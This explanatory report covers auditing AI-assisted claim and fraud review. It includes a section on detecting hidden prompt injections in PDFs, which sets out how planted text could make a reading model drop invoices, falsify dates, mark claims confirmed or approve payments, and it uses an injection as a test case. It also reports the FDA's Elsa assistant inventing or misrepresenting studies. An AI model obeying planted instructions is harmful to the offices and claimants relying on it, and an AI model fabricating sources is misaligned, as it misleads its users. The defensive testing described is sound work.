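The first defence is to compare the text that software extracts from a file with the text visible on the page. Before any model reads the file, a program should make an image of each page, read the words in the image and look for extracted text that is missing from it. Small differences are common because software misreads characters in poor scans, so the program should look for whole missing phrases.

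This check has to come before conversion to plain text, which discards the evidence of where text was and whether anyone could see it. Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026), in *CrackedPDFs*, tested how useful that evidence is. In July 2026 they released 29,322 generated PDFs, of which 9,774 contained hidden instructions. The others were clean originals or harmless variants of the same documents. These are the results on 2,919 files kept out of training:

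| Detector | F1 |
|---|---|
| PromptGuard, reading extracted text | 0.390 |
| Logistic regression, layout only | 0.502 |
| Fixed rules | 0.623 |
| XGBoost, layout only | 0.651 |
| Layout and text combined | 0.960 |

Neither kind of evidence was enough alone. PromptGuard found only 25.2% of the injected files from their text, while the combined detector found all but two of 973. A simple model that used only word frequencies got a perfect score, but Thienpreecha and Subramanian discounted the result because the model had relied partly on markers left by their own generator.

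The combined detector raised 78 false alarms. Its reported accuracy implies that nearly all of them were on the 973 harmless variants, a rate of about 8%. It was less reliable on kinds of hidden text absent from its training, and for one kind it ranked the injected file above its harmless variant only 42.4% of the time, which is worse than chance. All the files were artificial one-page documents from known templates, so the scores probably overstate how well the detector would do on real claims.

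The second defence is to convert every file to the same plain form, which contains only the readable text and the document's structure. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, proposed a way to do this in April for agencies that award research grants:

1. Compute a hash of the submitted file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file.
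2. Convert the file to the plain form and compute a second hash.
3. Record anything suspicious in a report instead of removing it silently.
4. Run the model in a protected part of the computer that operators can't read or change.
5. Sign a record containing the hashes, the model and scoring rules used, the time and the answer.

A human panel then makes the decision. An auditor can later use the record to confirm that the agency used the approved model and didn't alter its answer. The two hashes also help show whether the conversion removed something it should have kept. But the record can't show that the evaluation was fair or correct. Bicakci acknowledges that the conversion can't remove every form of hidden text. The conversion also leaves visible instructions in place. The design is untested. A small office could adopt the hashes and the report of suspicious text without the special hardware.

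### Screening, then separating reading from acting

Screening comes third because a screen needs the whole text in readable form. On present evidence, a language model or a cascade is a better choice than the guards in the contract study. The screen should also receive any text that the conversion removed, so that the office learns of an attempt to steer the review even if the reviewing model never reads that text.

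The fourth defence is to assume that some instructions will get through, and to give the model that reads the supplier's file no power to act. It shouldn't be able to approve a payment, send an email, change a register or open other suppliers' files. David C passes on the rule that a model should have no more power than the person whose text it is reading. A supplier can't approve its own payment, so a model reading the supplier's letter shouldn't be able to approve it either.

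The reading model returns only the fields in the extraction record. An ordinary program checks them and passes them to a reviewer. Quotations need care because they contain the supplier's own words. If the system passes them to a second model that can send emails or make payments, it can also pass on a planted instruction.

Separation limits the damage but doesn't ensure that the model reads the document correctly. A misled model can still return a false amount in a valid field, so the system also needs the earlier checks against source locations and outside records.

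### When the screen finds something

If the system detects an attempt to steer the review, it should report this to a person as a finding, with the original file, the exact passage, its location and whether it was visible on the page. Heimann and colleagues recommend alerting a lawyer rather than blocking the document automatically, although frequent false alarms would make the lawyer less attentive.

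A person has to assess the finding because text that looks planted can have an innocent origin. CIJMG's *O fenômeno do prompt oculto como nova modalidade de litigância de má-fé* (2026), a note for judges in the Brazilian state of Minas Gerais, treats hidden prompts as deliberate manipulation, which is reasonable to suspect when someone has concealed an instruction that favours them. But Heimann and colleagues point out that a leftover drafting note can look exactly like one kind of attack. A supplier may also have copied the passage from someone else's template. The reviewer should ask who prepared the file and compare it with earlier versions before judging intent. In Connecticut, the judge held a hearing before imposing the sanction.

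In the supplier's invented claim, suppose the comparison finds a sentence in the cover letter's extracted text that is missing from the printed page. The program saves the original, removes the sentence from the copy for the reading model and alerts a reviewer. If the program had missed the sentence, the effect would depend on what the instruction asked for:

| If the model were misled into | Result | Safeguard |
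|---|---|---|
| Leaving out the third invoice | The total falls to €990,000, and the €62,000 excess disappears | Compare with the authority's own copies of the invoices |
| Reporting an earlier filing date | The late claim appears to be on time | Use the authority's own record of receipt |
| Marking the auditor's confirmation as checked | An unsupported claim appears to be a fact | Accept "confirmed" only with evidence from outside the file |
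| Approving the payment | None | The reading model has no access to payments |

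## Setting thresholds and testing the system before use

After building these checks, an office still has to decide how suspicious a claim must look before anyone investigates it. It should also find out how often its flags will be right and how much fraud will pass unflagged before the system handles real claims.

### What a flag is worth

Suppose an office receives 100,000 claims a year, of which 500 (0.5%) are fraudulent. Its screen has a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 5%. The screen flags 400 of the fraudulent claims but also 4,975 of the 99,500 honest ones, so its precision is 400 / 5,375, or 7.4%. Investigators will review more than 12 honest claims for every fraudulent one.

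If b is the base rate, r the recall and f the false positive rate,

precision = b × r / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

Each row below changes one number in the example.

| Change | Frauds flagged | Honest claims flagged | Precision | Frauds missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 4,975 | 7.4% | 100 |
| Recall falls to 50% | 250 | 4,975 | 4.8% | 250 |
| Recall rises to 100% | 500 | 4,975 | 9.1% | 0 |
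| False positive rate falls to 1% | 400 | 995 | 28.7% | 100 |
| Base rate is 2% | 1,600 | 4,900 | 24.6% | 400 |

Recall could fall to 50% if fraudsters learned which claims get through. The office might not notice, because the total number of flags would drop by less than 3%. The table also shows that when fraud is rare, even perfect recall improves precision only a little, while reducing false positives improves it a lot.

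*HALLMARK* (2026) found the same effect in a related task, detecting invented references in scientific papers. If 2% of references were invented, only 4.0% of GPT-5.1's flags would be correct, which implies that it was only about twice as likely to flag an invented reference as a real one. Gemini 2.5 Flash detected fewer of the invented references, but 9.3% of its flags would be correct because it raised far fewer false alarms.

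Few offices know their base rate of fraud. GAO's *Nine Ways Congress Can Combat Fraud in the Federal Government* puts the US government's annual fraud losses between $233 billion and $521 billion. GovIntegrity (2026), in *GAO Just Nearly Doubled the Federal Fraud Bill*, reports a separate GAO estimate for tax fraud of roughly 2% to 6% of federal tax owed. Both estimates measure money, and a few large frauds can make the share of money lost to fraud much higher than the share of claims that are fraudulent. An office can estimate its own base rate by investigating a random sample of claims.

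### Choosing a threshold from the costs

A lower threshold catches more fraud and flags more honest people. The right level depends on what each mistake costs. Let L be the loss from a fraud that nobody investigates, and W the cost of investigating an honest claim, including staff time and the harm to the claimant. If p is the probability that a claim is fraudulent, flagging it is worthwhile when

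p × L > (1 − p) × W, or p > W / (W + L)

If a missed fraud loses €10,000 and a wrongful investigation costs €500, the threshold for investigating a claim is a fraud probability of 500 / 10,500, or 4.8%. The screen in the example saves €4 million by catching 400 frauds and spends about €2.5 million investigating honest claims. If recall falls to 50%, the savings drop to €2.5 million and the screen barely breaks even.

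A screen that pays for itself on average may still have too low a threshold. These are invented results for one screen at three settings, with the same costs:

| Threshold | Frauds flagged | Honest claims flagged | Precision | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 250 | 300 | 45.5% | €2.35 million |
| Medium | 340 | 1,200 | 22.1% | €2.80 million |
| Low | 400 | 4,975 | 7.4% | €1.51 million |

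Lowering the threshold from medium to low catches 60 more frauds but flags 3,775 more honest claims. Only 1.6% of the extra flags are correct, well below the required 4.8%, so the office should keep the medium threshold.

The €500 is the hardest number to justify, because much of the harm falls on the claimant. A delayed payment that merely inconveniences a large supplier may cause a family serious hardship. Setting a separate threshold for each action helps. Comparing a claim with a register does the claimant no harm, so the office can do it on slight suspicion, but suspending a payment should require much stronger evidence.

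The number of investigators also limits how many flags are useful. *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026) assumes that each alert takes an analyst an hour. At that rate, the 5,375 flags in the example would take about three analysts a full year. The study picks the lowest threshold that gives at least 90% precision in one period, then measures recall in a later period. It also reports how many alerts the system raises per 10,000 transactions.

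Some fraud systems have to be far stricter than the one in the example. *SAGE* (2026) reports recall at a false positive rate of one in 10,000, a rate it describes as typical of fraud systems in use. At that rate, a system would wrongly flag about ten in 100,000 claims.

### Precision and recall in published tests

Lawyers have measured the accuracy of document screening for years, because courts require each side to hand over relevant documents. *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (Cormack and Grossman, 2026) reanalysed a law firm's test of Relativity's generative AI review tool on 45,004 documents from the opioid industry. An expert read a random sample of 1,000 documents and found 73 relevant. The tool had a recall of 87.7% and a precision of 28.6%.

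These figures imply a false positive rate of about 17%. With the same recall and false positive rate, the tool's precision would be about 2.5% if only 0.5% of documents were relevant. A vendor's precision figure is therefore of little use without the share of test documents that were relevant.

The law firm had reported that the AI tool's recall was far higher than the 64.4% of an older machine-learning tool. But junior lawyers had removed documents from the older tool's results and not from the AI tool's. When the lawyers filtered both sets of results, recall was 64% for the older tool and 59.5% for the AI tool. Without that filtering, it was 97.2% and 88%, although the older tool reached 97.2% by selecting about three quarters of all the documents. Cormack and Grossman consider the two tools comparable. They also report that older methods did at least as well, but this finding deserves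 some caution because they developed those methods themselves.

High precision is possible even when relevant documents are rare. In a 2009 evaluation that Cormack and Grossman cite, between 0.3% and 1.5% of 569,034 emails were relevant to each request. Reviews that combined people and software reached 67% to 88% precision and 69% to 87% recall. Such precision at that recall requires a false positive rate well below 1%.

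Results in fraud screening vary widely:

- On money-laundering alerts, *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) reports 18% precision and 78% recall for fixed rules, and 31% and 60% for a language model alone. A system that also retrieved evidence for the model reached 53% precision.
- On bookkeeping entries, *AuditCopilot* (2025) found that GPT-5-mini missed no suspicious entries but raised 466 false alarms. A smaller model, Mistral-8B, raised only 12, with a recall of 98%.
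- On transactions of which a third were illicit, six of the seven models in *AMLworld-Compact* (2026) flagged at least 97% of everything when the prompt contained no examples.

### Using a model's confidence as a score

Setting a threshold requires a graded score, but a language model often gives only a verdict or a few categories. Cormack and Grossman found only two usable settings in the legal tool, one strict and one liberal, and no principled way to choose between them. An office could ask the model for a probability instead, but it would then need to know whether the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that they match how often the model is right. Confidence scores can rank answers well and still be badly calibrated. For example, a model might assign 99% to answers that are right 80% of the time and 95% to answers that are right half the time.

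*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, July 2026) tested 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, three times each. It used the Brier score, the average of (p − y)², where p is the model's stated probability that its answer is right and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. At 90% confidence, a wrong answer adds 0.81 to the sum and a right one adds 0.01. Guessing among four options and stating 25% confidence gives an expected score of 0.1875.

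Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both had a Brier score of 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question. Five models did worse than honest guessing. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worst, at 0.367, although it was one of the newest Google models in the test. The Brier score also depends on accuracy, so these differences partly reflect how often the models were right.

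The questions included mental arithmetic and the fifth word of a chapter in a Harry Potter novel, which are very different from reading claims. Calibration also depends heavily on difficulty. *Humanity's Last Exam* reports, in figures from May 2026, that Gemini 3.1 Pro had a calibration error of 51% on a set of very hard academic questions, and that the other three leading models had errors of 38% to 50%. Small models are often worse. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong.

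An office can correct the scores using its own past cases. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* describes this as imposing calibration from outside, using data set aside for the purpose. Suppose the model gives 500 randomly chosen past claims a fraud score of "80%", and investigators find that 30 were fraudulent. A score of 80% then means a 6% probability of fraud, which is above the 4.8% threshold in the example. The correction applies only to that model, prompt and kind of claim, and it will become less accurate as the claims change.

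### How small errors add up

If a file has 40 fields, and each is correct 99% of the time independently of the others, all 40 will be correct in 67% of files (0.99⁴⁰). For 99% of files to be fully correct, each field would have to be correct 99.975% of the time.

*InsClaimBench* (2026) measured this in October 2026 on 3,780 synthetic insurance claims. For each claim, the models had to decide whether each of about 23 rules was met. The last column below shows the expected result if errors were independent and every claim had exactly 23 rules.

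| Model | Single rules right | All rules in a claim right | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.48% | 36.90% | 35% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 94.58% | 31.96% | 28% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 89.31% | 14.68% | 7% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 87.13% | 26.51% | 4% |

DeepSeek's model got every rule right about six times as often as independent errors would predict, because its errors were concentrated in certain rules. It misjudged one property insurance rule in 77% of the relevant claims. GPT-5.6 Sol was wrong 44% of the time on whether a property policy excluded an expense. Concentrated errors are easier to manage because an office that measures each rule separately can assign the rules with the highest error rates to a person.

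Four claims experts judged a sample of the same claims. They got 93.99% of individual rules right, slightly fewer than GPT-5.6 Sol, but reportedly got every rule right in 92.46% of claims. If both figures are correct, the experts misjudged about four in five rules in the few claims where they made any mistake. That is odd enough to suggest a reporting error, so the comparison with the models is uncertain.

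Checking only the final decision can miss mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol decided correctly whether to pay in 80.05% of claims, but in 48.20% of all claims it was right about payment and wrong about at least one rule. It answered the rules and the payment question in separate requests, so the test doesn't show whether a system that calculates payments from the rule answers would do better or worse.

### Why asking again is a weak check

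If a model misreads 2% of values and its errors are independent, two readings of the same value will both be wrong 0.04% of the time. If half of the errors instead come from problems that make every reading wrong, such as a poor scan or a missing heading, both readings will be wrong at least 1% of the time, or 25 times as often, and they may well give the same wrong value.

Checking results with a different model helps less than one might expect, because models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 42% of the time on one set of tests and 60% on another, both at least about double the baseline. More accurate models had more errors in common. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, compared with 0.1 to 0.3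 typically found among people.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested whether a vote among 15 models would improve accuracy. The majority answer was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. A vote that includes weaker models can be less accurate than the best model even if their errors are unrelated. But when models failed on a question, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average, so many of the errors were shared.

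Agreement is therefore weak evidence that an answer is right. Disagreement is more useful because it shows that at least one answer is wrong, so a person can check that file. To confirm an answer, an office needs a source that doesn't share the model's weaknesses, such as an official register.

Repeated runs measure consistency. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) distinguishes stability across repeated runs of the same prompt from stability across versions that differ in irrelevant details. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) tested both on 544 prompts that people find easy, arranged in groups of four similar tasks. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try, but on average they answered every task correctly on every repeat in only 85.8% of the groups. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%, according to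 *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026).

Kelly and colleagues built each group from a prompt that at least one model had already failed, and 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, so the gap may be smaller in an ordinary text review. But Claude Opus 5.5 was also inconsistent on the audit worksheets in FinancialAuditBench. In a payment review, such inconsistency could give two suppliers with equivalent files different verdicts. An office should run each test file several times and also vary details that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the attachments.

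### Building the test

The test should start with real past cases, because invented ones are usually tidier. To find such cases, Liu and colleagues began with US enforcement cases, kept those that clearly described the period and method of fraud, and looked for the company's original and corrected filings. An office can do the same with claims it later corrected. This makes the labels more reliable but leaves out unclear cases. It also leaves out kinds of fraud that nobody has caught, so the measured recall will probably be too high.

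People disagree about the right answer more than most test reports show. Among the opioid documents, the junior lawyers rejected 34% of those the expert considered relevant, and the expert rejected 61% of those the lawyers had accepted. Even a single expert can label the same document differently the second time. At least two people should label each case independently, and the office should settle their disagreements before it scores the model.

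Past cases rarely contain enough examples of every error, so the testers also need to plant some. For the supplier's invented claim, they could make these changes:

| Type of error | Planted change | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Delete the heading "€ thousand" | Unit recorded as "not stated", and a person opens the original |
| Period | Add a table of invoices from an earlier contract | Only the current contract's invoices in the total |
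| Old rule | Date the contract February 2025 | Nine months to file |
| New rule | Keep the 2023 contract but move acceptance to January 2025 | Six months to file |
| False assertion | Name an auditor who, when asked, denies confirming the total | Claim not recorded as confirmed |
| Prompt injection | Add a sentence saying that the deadline needs no review | Deadline still checked, sentence reported to a person |
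| None | Use a correct, timely claim with ordinary wording | No flag |

The last row matters as much as the others, because a system that flags everything passes all the rest.

Planted errors have to look like real ones. Some of Panda's were easier to spot because they had stray decimals. Panda used errors of six sizes, from 0.5% to 20% of the original figure, and didn't count an error as missed if the changed item wasn't in the text the model received. An office should still record these cases, since they reveal a fault in the conversion or search.

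Changing one fact at a time also tests whether the model changes the rest of its answer to match. *InsClaimBench* made 3,405 pairs of claims this way. In pairs where GPT-5.6 Sol judged every changed rule correctly and got the first payment right, it still got the second payment wrong 11% of the time. Testing each claim on its own could not have linked these errors to the changed fact.

Each type of error needs its own score, because a high overall score can hide poor results on one type. If a test has 90 unit errors and 10 errors involving old rules, a system that catches all of the unit errors and none of the others scores 90%. On FinED-Bench, GPT-4o scored far lower on calculation errors than it did overall.

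The test should also use cases decided after the model's training ended, since the model may have learned how older public cases turned out. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams* (2026) acknowledges this weakness in its own test. The exams and answers were public and web search was not switched off, so some correct answers may have come from memory or a search. *JFinBench* (2026) reduces the problem by taking its questions from the latest Japanese financial certification exams. An office's private files are less likely to be in the training data than published court rulings or company accounts, but recent cases are safer whether the material is private or public.

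The testers should divide the cases into two sets, using the first to improve the prompt and choose the threshold and keeping the second for the final test. If they use the same cases for both, they may adjust the system until it suits those cases, and the score will be too high. They should write down the results the system must achieve before they run the final test.

### How many cases are enough

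If a system's true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n random cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so 3/n is the 95% upper limit on the error rate after a test without errors. If a test of 300 random cases finds no errors, the error rate is below 1% with 95% confidence. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes 3,000 cases without errors. A single error in 300 cases raises the upper limit to about 1.6%.

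The test cases have to be independent. Eight files with 40 fields each provide 320 fields, but one bad scan can cause errors in many of them at once, so they are much weaker evidence than 320 fields from 320 files.

Recall is harder to measure because only the real problems in a sample count toward it. In the opioid sample of 1,000 documents, only the 73 relevant ones counted, and the 95% interval for recall was 77.9% to 94.2%. With a fraud rate of 0.5%, a random sample would need about 14,600 claims to contain 73 frauds. The practical solution is to measure recall on a collection of known frauds and the false positive rate on honest claims, then combine them with the base rate in the precision formula.

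None of these limits applies when an opponent chooses the case. Suppose one in every 1,000 wordings of a false claim gets past the screen. A random test of 300 wordings has a 74% chance of finding none of them, in which case the office will report an error rate below 1%. But a fraudster who finds a wording that gets past the screen can use it every time, so the error rate against that person is 100%.

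In adversarial testing, people try to defeat the system and can revise each attempt after seeing the result. The time and number of attempts they need are a useful measure of how hard the system is to defeat. If a tester gets a false claim through in an afternoon, a supplier with €62,000 at stake can probably do so too.

### Sampling the unflagged files

An office that investigates only flagged claims can measure precision but doesn't learn how many frauds it missed. In the example, when recall falls to 50%, 250 frauds remain among 94,775 unflagged claims. The only dependable way to estimate this number is to investigate a random sample of the unflagged claims.

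The sample has to be large, because 250 frauds are only 0.26% of the unflagged claims. A sample of 300 would contain no fraud about 45% of the time. Even if all 300 claims were honest, the upper limit on the fraud rate would be 1%, which would allow almost 950 missed frauds, nearly twice the total number of frauds in the example. If all the claims in a sample of 3,000 were honest, the limit would fall to about 95 missed frauds.

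An office can spread the work by sampling about 60 unflagged claims a week. Investigators need evidence from outside the file, such as the buyer's copy of an invoice. They will still overlook some frauds, so the estimate is a minimum. The office can also check claims that are large or just below the threshold, but it should report them separately because they are not a random sample.

### When to test again

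A test result applies only to the combination of model, instructions and rules that the office tested. A newer model isn't always better for a given task. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was worse calibrated than Google's previous generation, and in Panda's test the older Claude Sonnet 4 raised no false alarms on accounts that newer models almost always flagged.

Small changes to the prompt can matter just as much. *AuditCopilot* normally gives the language model a score from an ordinary program that detects unusual entries. When the prompt left out that score, false alarms from one model, Gemma-7B, rose from 32 to 1,973.

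The model can also change without any decision by the office. The Iranian exam study used a web service whose model version, hidden instructions and settings could change without notice, so nobody can repeat the test exactly. An office should use a fixed version where the supplier offers one and save the version number with every answer. If no fixed version is available, it can run a small set of known files through the model every day and investigate any change in the results.

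Before a planned change, the office should run the old and new systems on the same files and have someone read every file where the verdicts differ. It should also repeat the full test, including the clean files and the attempts to defeat the system. If a rule has changed, it should add cases dated just before and just after the change. Fraudsters can adapt while the system stays the same, so the office should also retest at regular intervals, using recent frauds found in the unflagged sample.

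## Human review and legal duties

Most offices rely on a person to catch the errors that testing misses, but people tend to check a machine's output too little when it is usually reliable. Psychologists call this automation bias. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes between commission errors, in which a person follows wrong advice despite evidence against it, and omission errors, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning. A claims reviewer makes a commission error by approving a wrong total, and may make an omission error by never opening a file that wasn't flagged.

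### How much a reviewer adds

Let e be the share of the model's answers that are wrong, c the share of those errors that the reviewer corrects, and h the share of right answers that the reviewer wrongly changes. The error rate after review is

e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × h

Suppose a model gets 2% of deadlines wrong. A reviewer who corrects 90% of these errors but wrongly changes 0.2% of the right answers reduces the error rate to about 0.4%. A reviewer who corrects 45% and wrongly changes 1% raises it to about 2.1%. The reviewer's own mistakes matter more when the model makes fewer errors. An office can measure both rates by mixing files with known answers into the reviewers' ordinary work, provided it tells them that it does this.

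### Experiments on automation bias

The clearest numbers come from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. To build trust, the first ten suggestions were correct. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists gave the right rating.

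| Radiologists | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

A useful product would be wrong less often than this one and so would harm fewer patients, but readers might also trust each of its suggestions more.

A 2026 trial, reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, found much less harm. Pathologists diagnosed cases with and without AI help. Of 5,264 diagnoses with help, 9.1% changed from wrong to right and 0.6% got worse. Only 12 met the strict definition of harm from adopting the AI's error. But these figures include the many diagnoses where the AI was right, so they don't measure how often pathologists resisted a wrong suggestion.

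Language models can both help and mislead the people who use them, as the title of *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) indicates. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulation with 223 health professionals in which correct AI advice helped greatly, but wrong advice made people less accurate than they were with no advice. Expertise seems to offer some protection. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a randomised experiment with 20 radiology residents, more training greatly reduced automation bias (odds ratio 0.09), but the small sample makes the size of the effect very uncertain.

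Other trials give reason to doubt that a person improves on the model. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved doctors' diagnoses whether it gave the first opinion or the second, but doctors working with the AI did not reliably do better than the AI alone. In an earlier trial, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well by itself.

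Human review may become a waste of money for checks that need only the text. But a claims reviewer can look for evidence outside the file, which a doctor reading a written test case can't do. In some cases, the law also requires a person to be involved.

These experiments concern medical decisions, so their numbers may not apply to contracts and claims. A claims office could run its own experiment by giving the same files to reviewers who see the model's answer and to others who don't. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) describes a similar design at ICML, a machine learning conference, which randomly assigned 1,008 reviewers to a conservative policy on language models and 912 to a permissive one. The study could compare reviews of the same paper because 940 papers had reviews from both groups.

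### Conditions for a useful check

A reviewer first needs enough time to read the relevant pages of the source. If that takes ten minutes and the office expects 20 files an hour, the reviewer has no time to check what the model wrote and can only approve it.

The source of each figure also has to be easy to find. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that people defer more to a machine when its output is harder to verify, and that explanations don't consistently help and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. A link to the table cell, its column heading and unit is therefore more useful than a model-written paragraph justifying the figure.

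Reviewers should be able to reject a model's answer as easily as they can accept it. If accepting takes one click but rejecting requires a written reason and a manager's approval, a busy reviewer will accept too often. The form should require the same short note either way, and the office shouldn't judge reviewers by how many files they close.

The reviewer should record an answer for each of the few facts that decide a case before seeing the model's answers. In the supplier's invented claim, these facts are the signing date, the acceptance date, the filing date and the rule that applies. A program then compares the two sets of answers and sends any difference to a second person. Everett and colleagues' result suggests that whether the reviewer or the model answers first matters little for average accuracy, but the average may not show what happens when the model is wrong. Independent reading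 takes longer, so it makes sense only where an error would change the decision.

### Elsa at the US Food and Drug Administration

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves drugs and medical devices, launched an internal assistant called Elsa, which ran on Anthropic's Claude, on 2 June 2025. *FDA’s Elsa AI tool gets mixed response from some staff* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports that Marty Makary, then the agency's commissioner, quoted a reviewer as saying that work that had taken two to three days now took six minutes. Either those six minutes included only a brief check of the answer, or they left out the checking time and the real saving was smaller.

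Staff who spoke anonymously to Al-Faruque disagreed about the tool. Two senior officials said that it named a former commissioner as the current one. The tool's knowledge ended in April 2024, so its answer was out of date. A reviewer who uploaded test reports and checked the answers found only two minor mistakes.

Later that month, the agency's chief AI officer, Jeremy Walsh, said that Elsa "can't hallucinate" when it works with documents, because the system forces it to give citations. RAPS's *FDA* (2025) reports that Walsh then limited the claim to questions about document libraries and accepted that Elsa could invent things elsewhere. Even the narrower claim is too strong, because a model can cite a real page and misreport it.

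In July 2025, CNN reported on interviews with six current and former FDA employees. According to Gizmodo's *FDA’s New Drug Approval AI Is Generating Fake Studies*, three said that Elsa invented studies or misrepresented real ones, while three said it helped with tasks such as meeting notes. Employees also said that it gave wrong answers about how many drugs of a certain class were approved for children. The agency replied that CNN had taken its information out of context and had relied on disgruntled former employees and on people who had never used the current version. It did not answer when Gizmodo asked what was inaccurate. Engadget's *FDA employees say the agency's Elsa generative AI hallucinates entire studies* (2025) reports that Makary acknowledged that Elsa could hallucinate and told CNN that staff did not have to use it.

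These accounts make it likely that Elsa invented some studies in 2025, but they can't show how often. None of them shows that an invented study affected an approval.

In February 2026 President Trump ordered a move away from Claude after a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, and the agency then switched Elsa to Google's Gemini, according to *Elsa's AI Model Migration* (Chew and Yang, 2026). The agency would have had to repeat any accuracy measurements it had made with Claude.

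Version 4.0 followed on 6 May 2026, with custom agents, data analysis and web search. The FDA also merged more than 40 data sources into one platform, HALO, and began connecting it to Elsa so that staff no longer have to upload each document. In its announcement, the FDA said that "human subject matter experts verify all inputs, analytic processes, and output implementation". Full verification would take up much of the time the tool saves. Athni (2026), in *US Food and Drug Administration Shifts to AI-Enhanced Regulatory Review*, adds that retrieval errors can now spread through a whole review, and that sudden staff cuts could leave too few people to check the output. The agency's parent department dismissed about 3,500 FDA employees in April 2025 and later rehired some.

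At a conference that month, officials said that AI helps the agency summarise literature, sort public comments and choose low-risk facilities for short inspections, according to Turow in *Report From FDLI Annual Meeting*. They also acknowledged using it in connection with warning letters about advertising, although the agency had publicly said that it did not use AI for enforcement communications. One official warned that the tools may report that 100 papers describe a substance as dangerous and three do not, without assessing the quality of any of them.

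By July, Makary, Walsh and the acting chief information officer had left. Tala Fakhouri, a former FDA official, told PharmaVoice that the agency still disclosed too little about how it uses AI, but doubted that it used Elsa for final decisions.

### Measured accuracy on FDA documents

No accuracy test of Elsa appears to be public. Officials mentioned an internal tool, REN Bench, that checks model outputs against the agency's own data. They also reported 98% accuracy for AI-assisted redaction of confidential information, but nobody can tell from that figure how much confidential information the tool missed without knowing how much of the text needed redacting.

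The closest published evidence comes from two tests of other systems. *Semantic Search of FDA Guidance Documents Using Generative AI* (Proestel, Jeng and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4 Turbo, a model from 2023, with retrieval from 711 FDA guidance documents. Three clinical experts graded 112 answers and found 69.6% fully correct, 17.0% correct but incomplete, and 13.4% with an error or nothing relevant.

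Of the 15 bad answers in the last group, eight came from retrieving the wrong document or section, three from misread tables, three from poor wording and one from outright invention. A system that never invented anything would still have given the other 14, so the public argument about whether Elsa hallucinates covers only a small part of the problem.

For *FDARxBench*, Xiong, Fisher and colleagues (2026) worked with FDA reviewers to build more than 17,000 questions about 700 drug labels. In March 2026 they tested ten models, including GPT-5.2 and a Claude Opus model.

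| Best score among ten models | Whole label supplied | Right passages supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Fact from one section | 56.2% | 81.7% |
| Facts from two sections | 47.3% | 82.2% |

Citations were also unreliable, with a best F1 of about 0.53 for matching the expected passages. One language model wrote the questions and another graded the answers. Labels often repeat a fact in several sections, so some citations that counted as wrong were probably right. Newer models may do better.

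### When European law treats a screen as high-risk

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists as high-risk the systems that public authorities use to decide whether people qualify for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits. It also lists systems that assess people's creditworthiness, or that assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance.

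The entry on creditworthiness exempts systems used to detect financial fraud, but the entry on public benefits has no such exemption. A bank's fraud screen therefore normally falls outside the high-risk class, while a benefits office's screen may fall inside it. A screen that only ranks benefit claims for investigation is harder to classify. Article 6 exempts some systems that only prepare for a human assessment, but never those that profile people, meaning that they automatically evaluate personal characteristics or behaviour. Scoring each claimant's likelihood of fraud will usually count as profiling.

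Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be designed so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Under Article 86, someone significantly affected by a decision based on such a system's output can ask for an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

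The Annex III duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026 under the Act as adopted in 2024. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest. An office therefore has to check the current amended text for the date that applies to it.

EU data protection law applies whether or not a system is high-risk. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It allows them only if a law authorises them, a contract requires them, or the person explicitly consents. Where a contract or consent is the basis, the person can demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. A law that permits automated decisions must include suitable safeguards.

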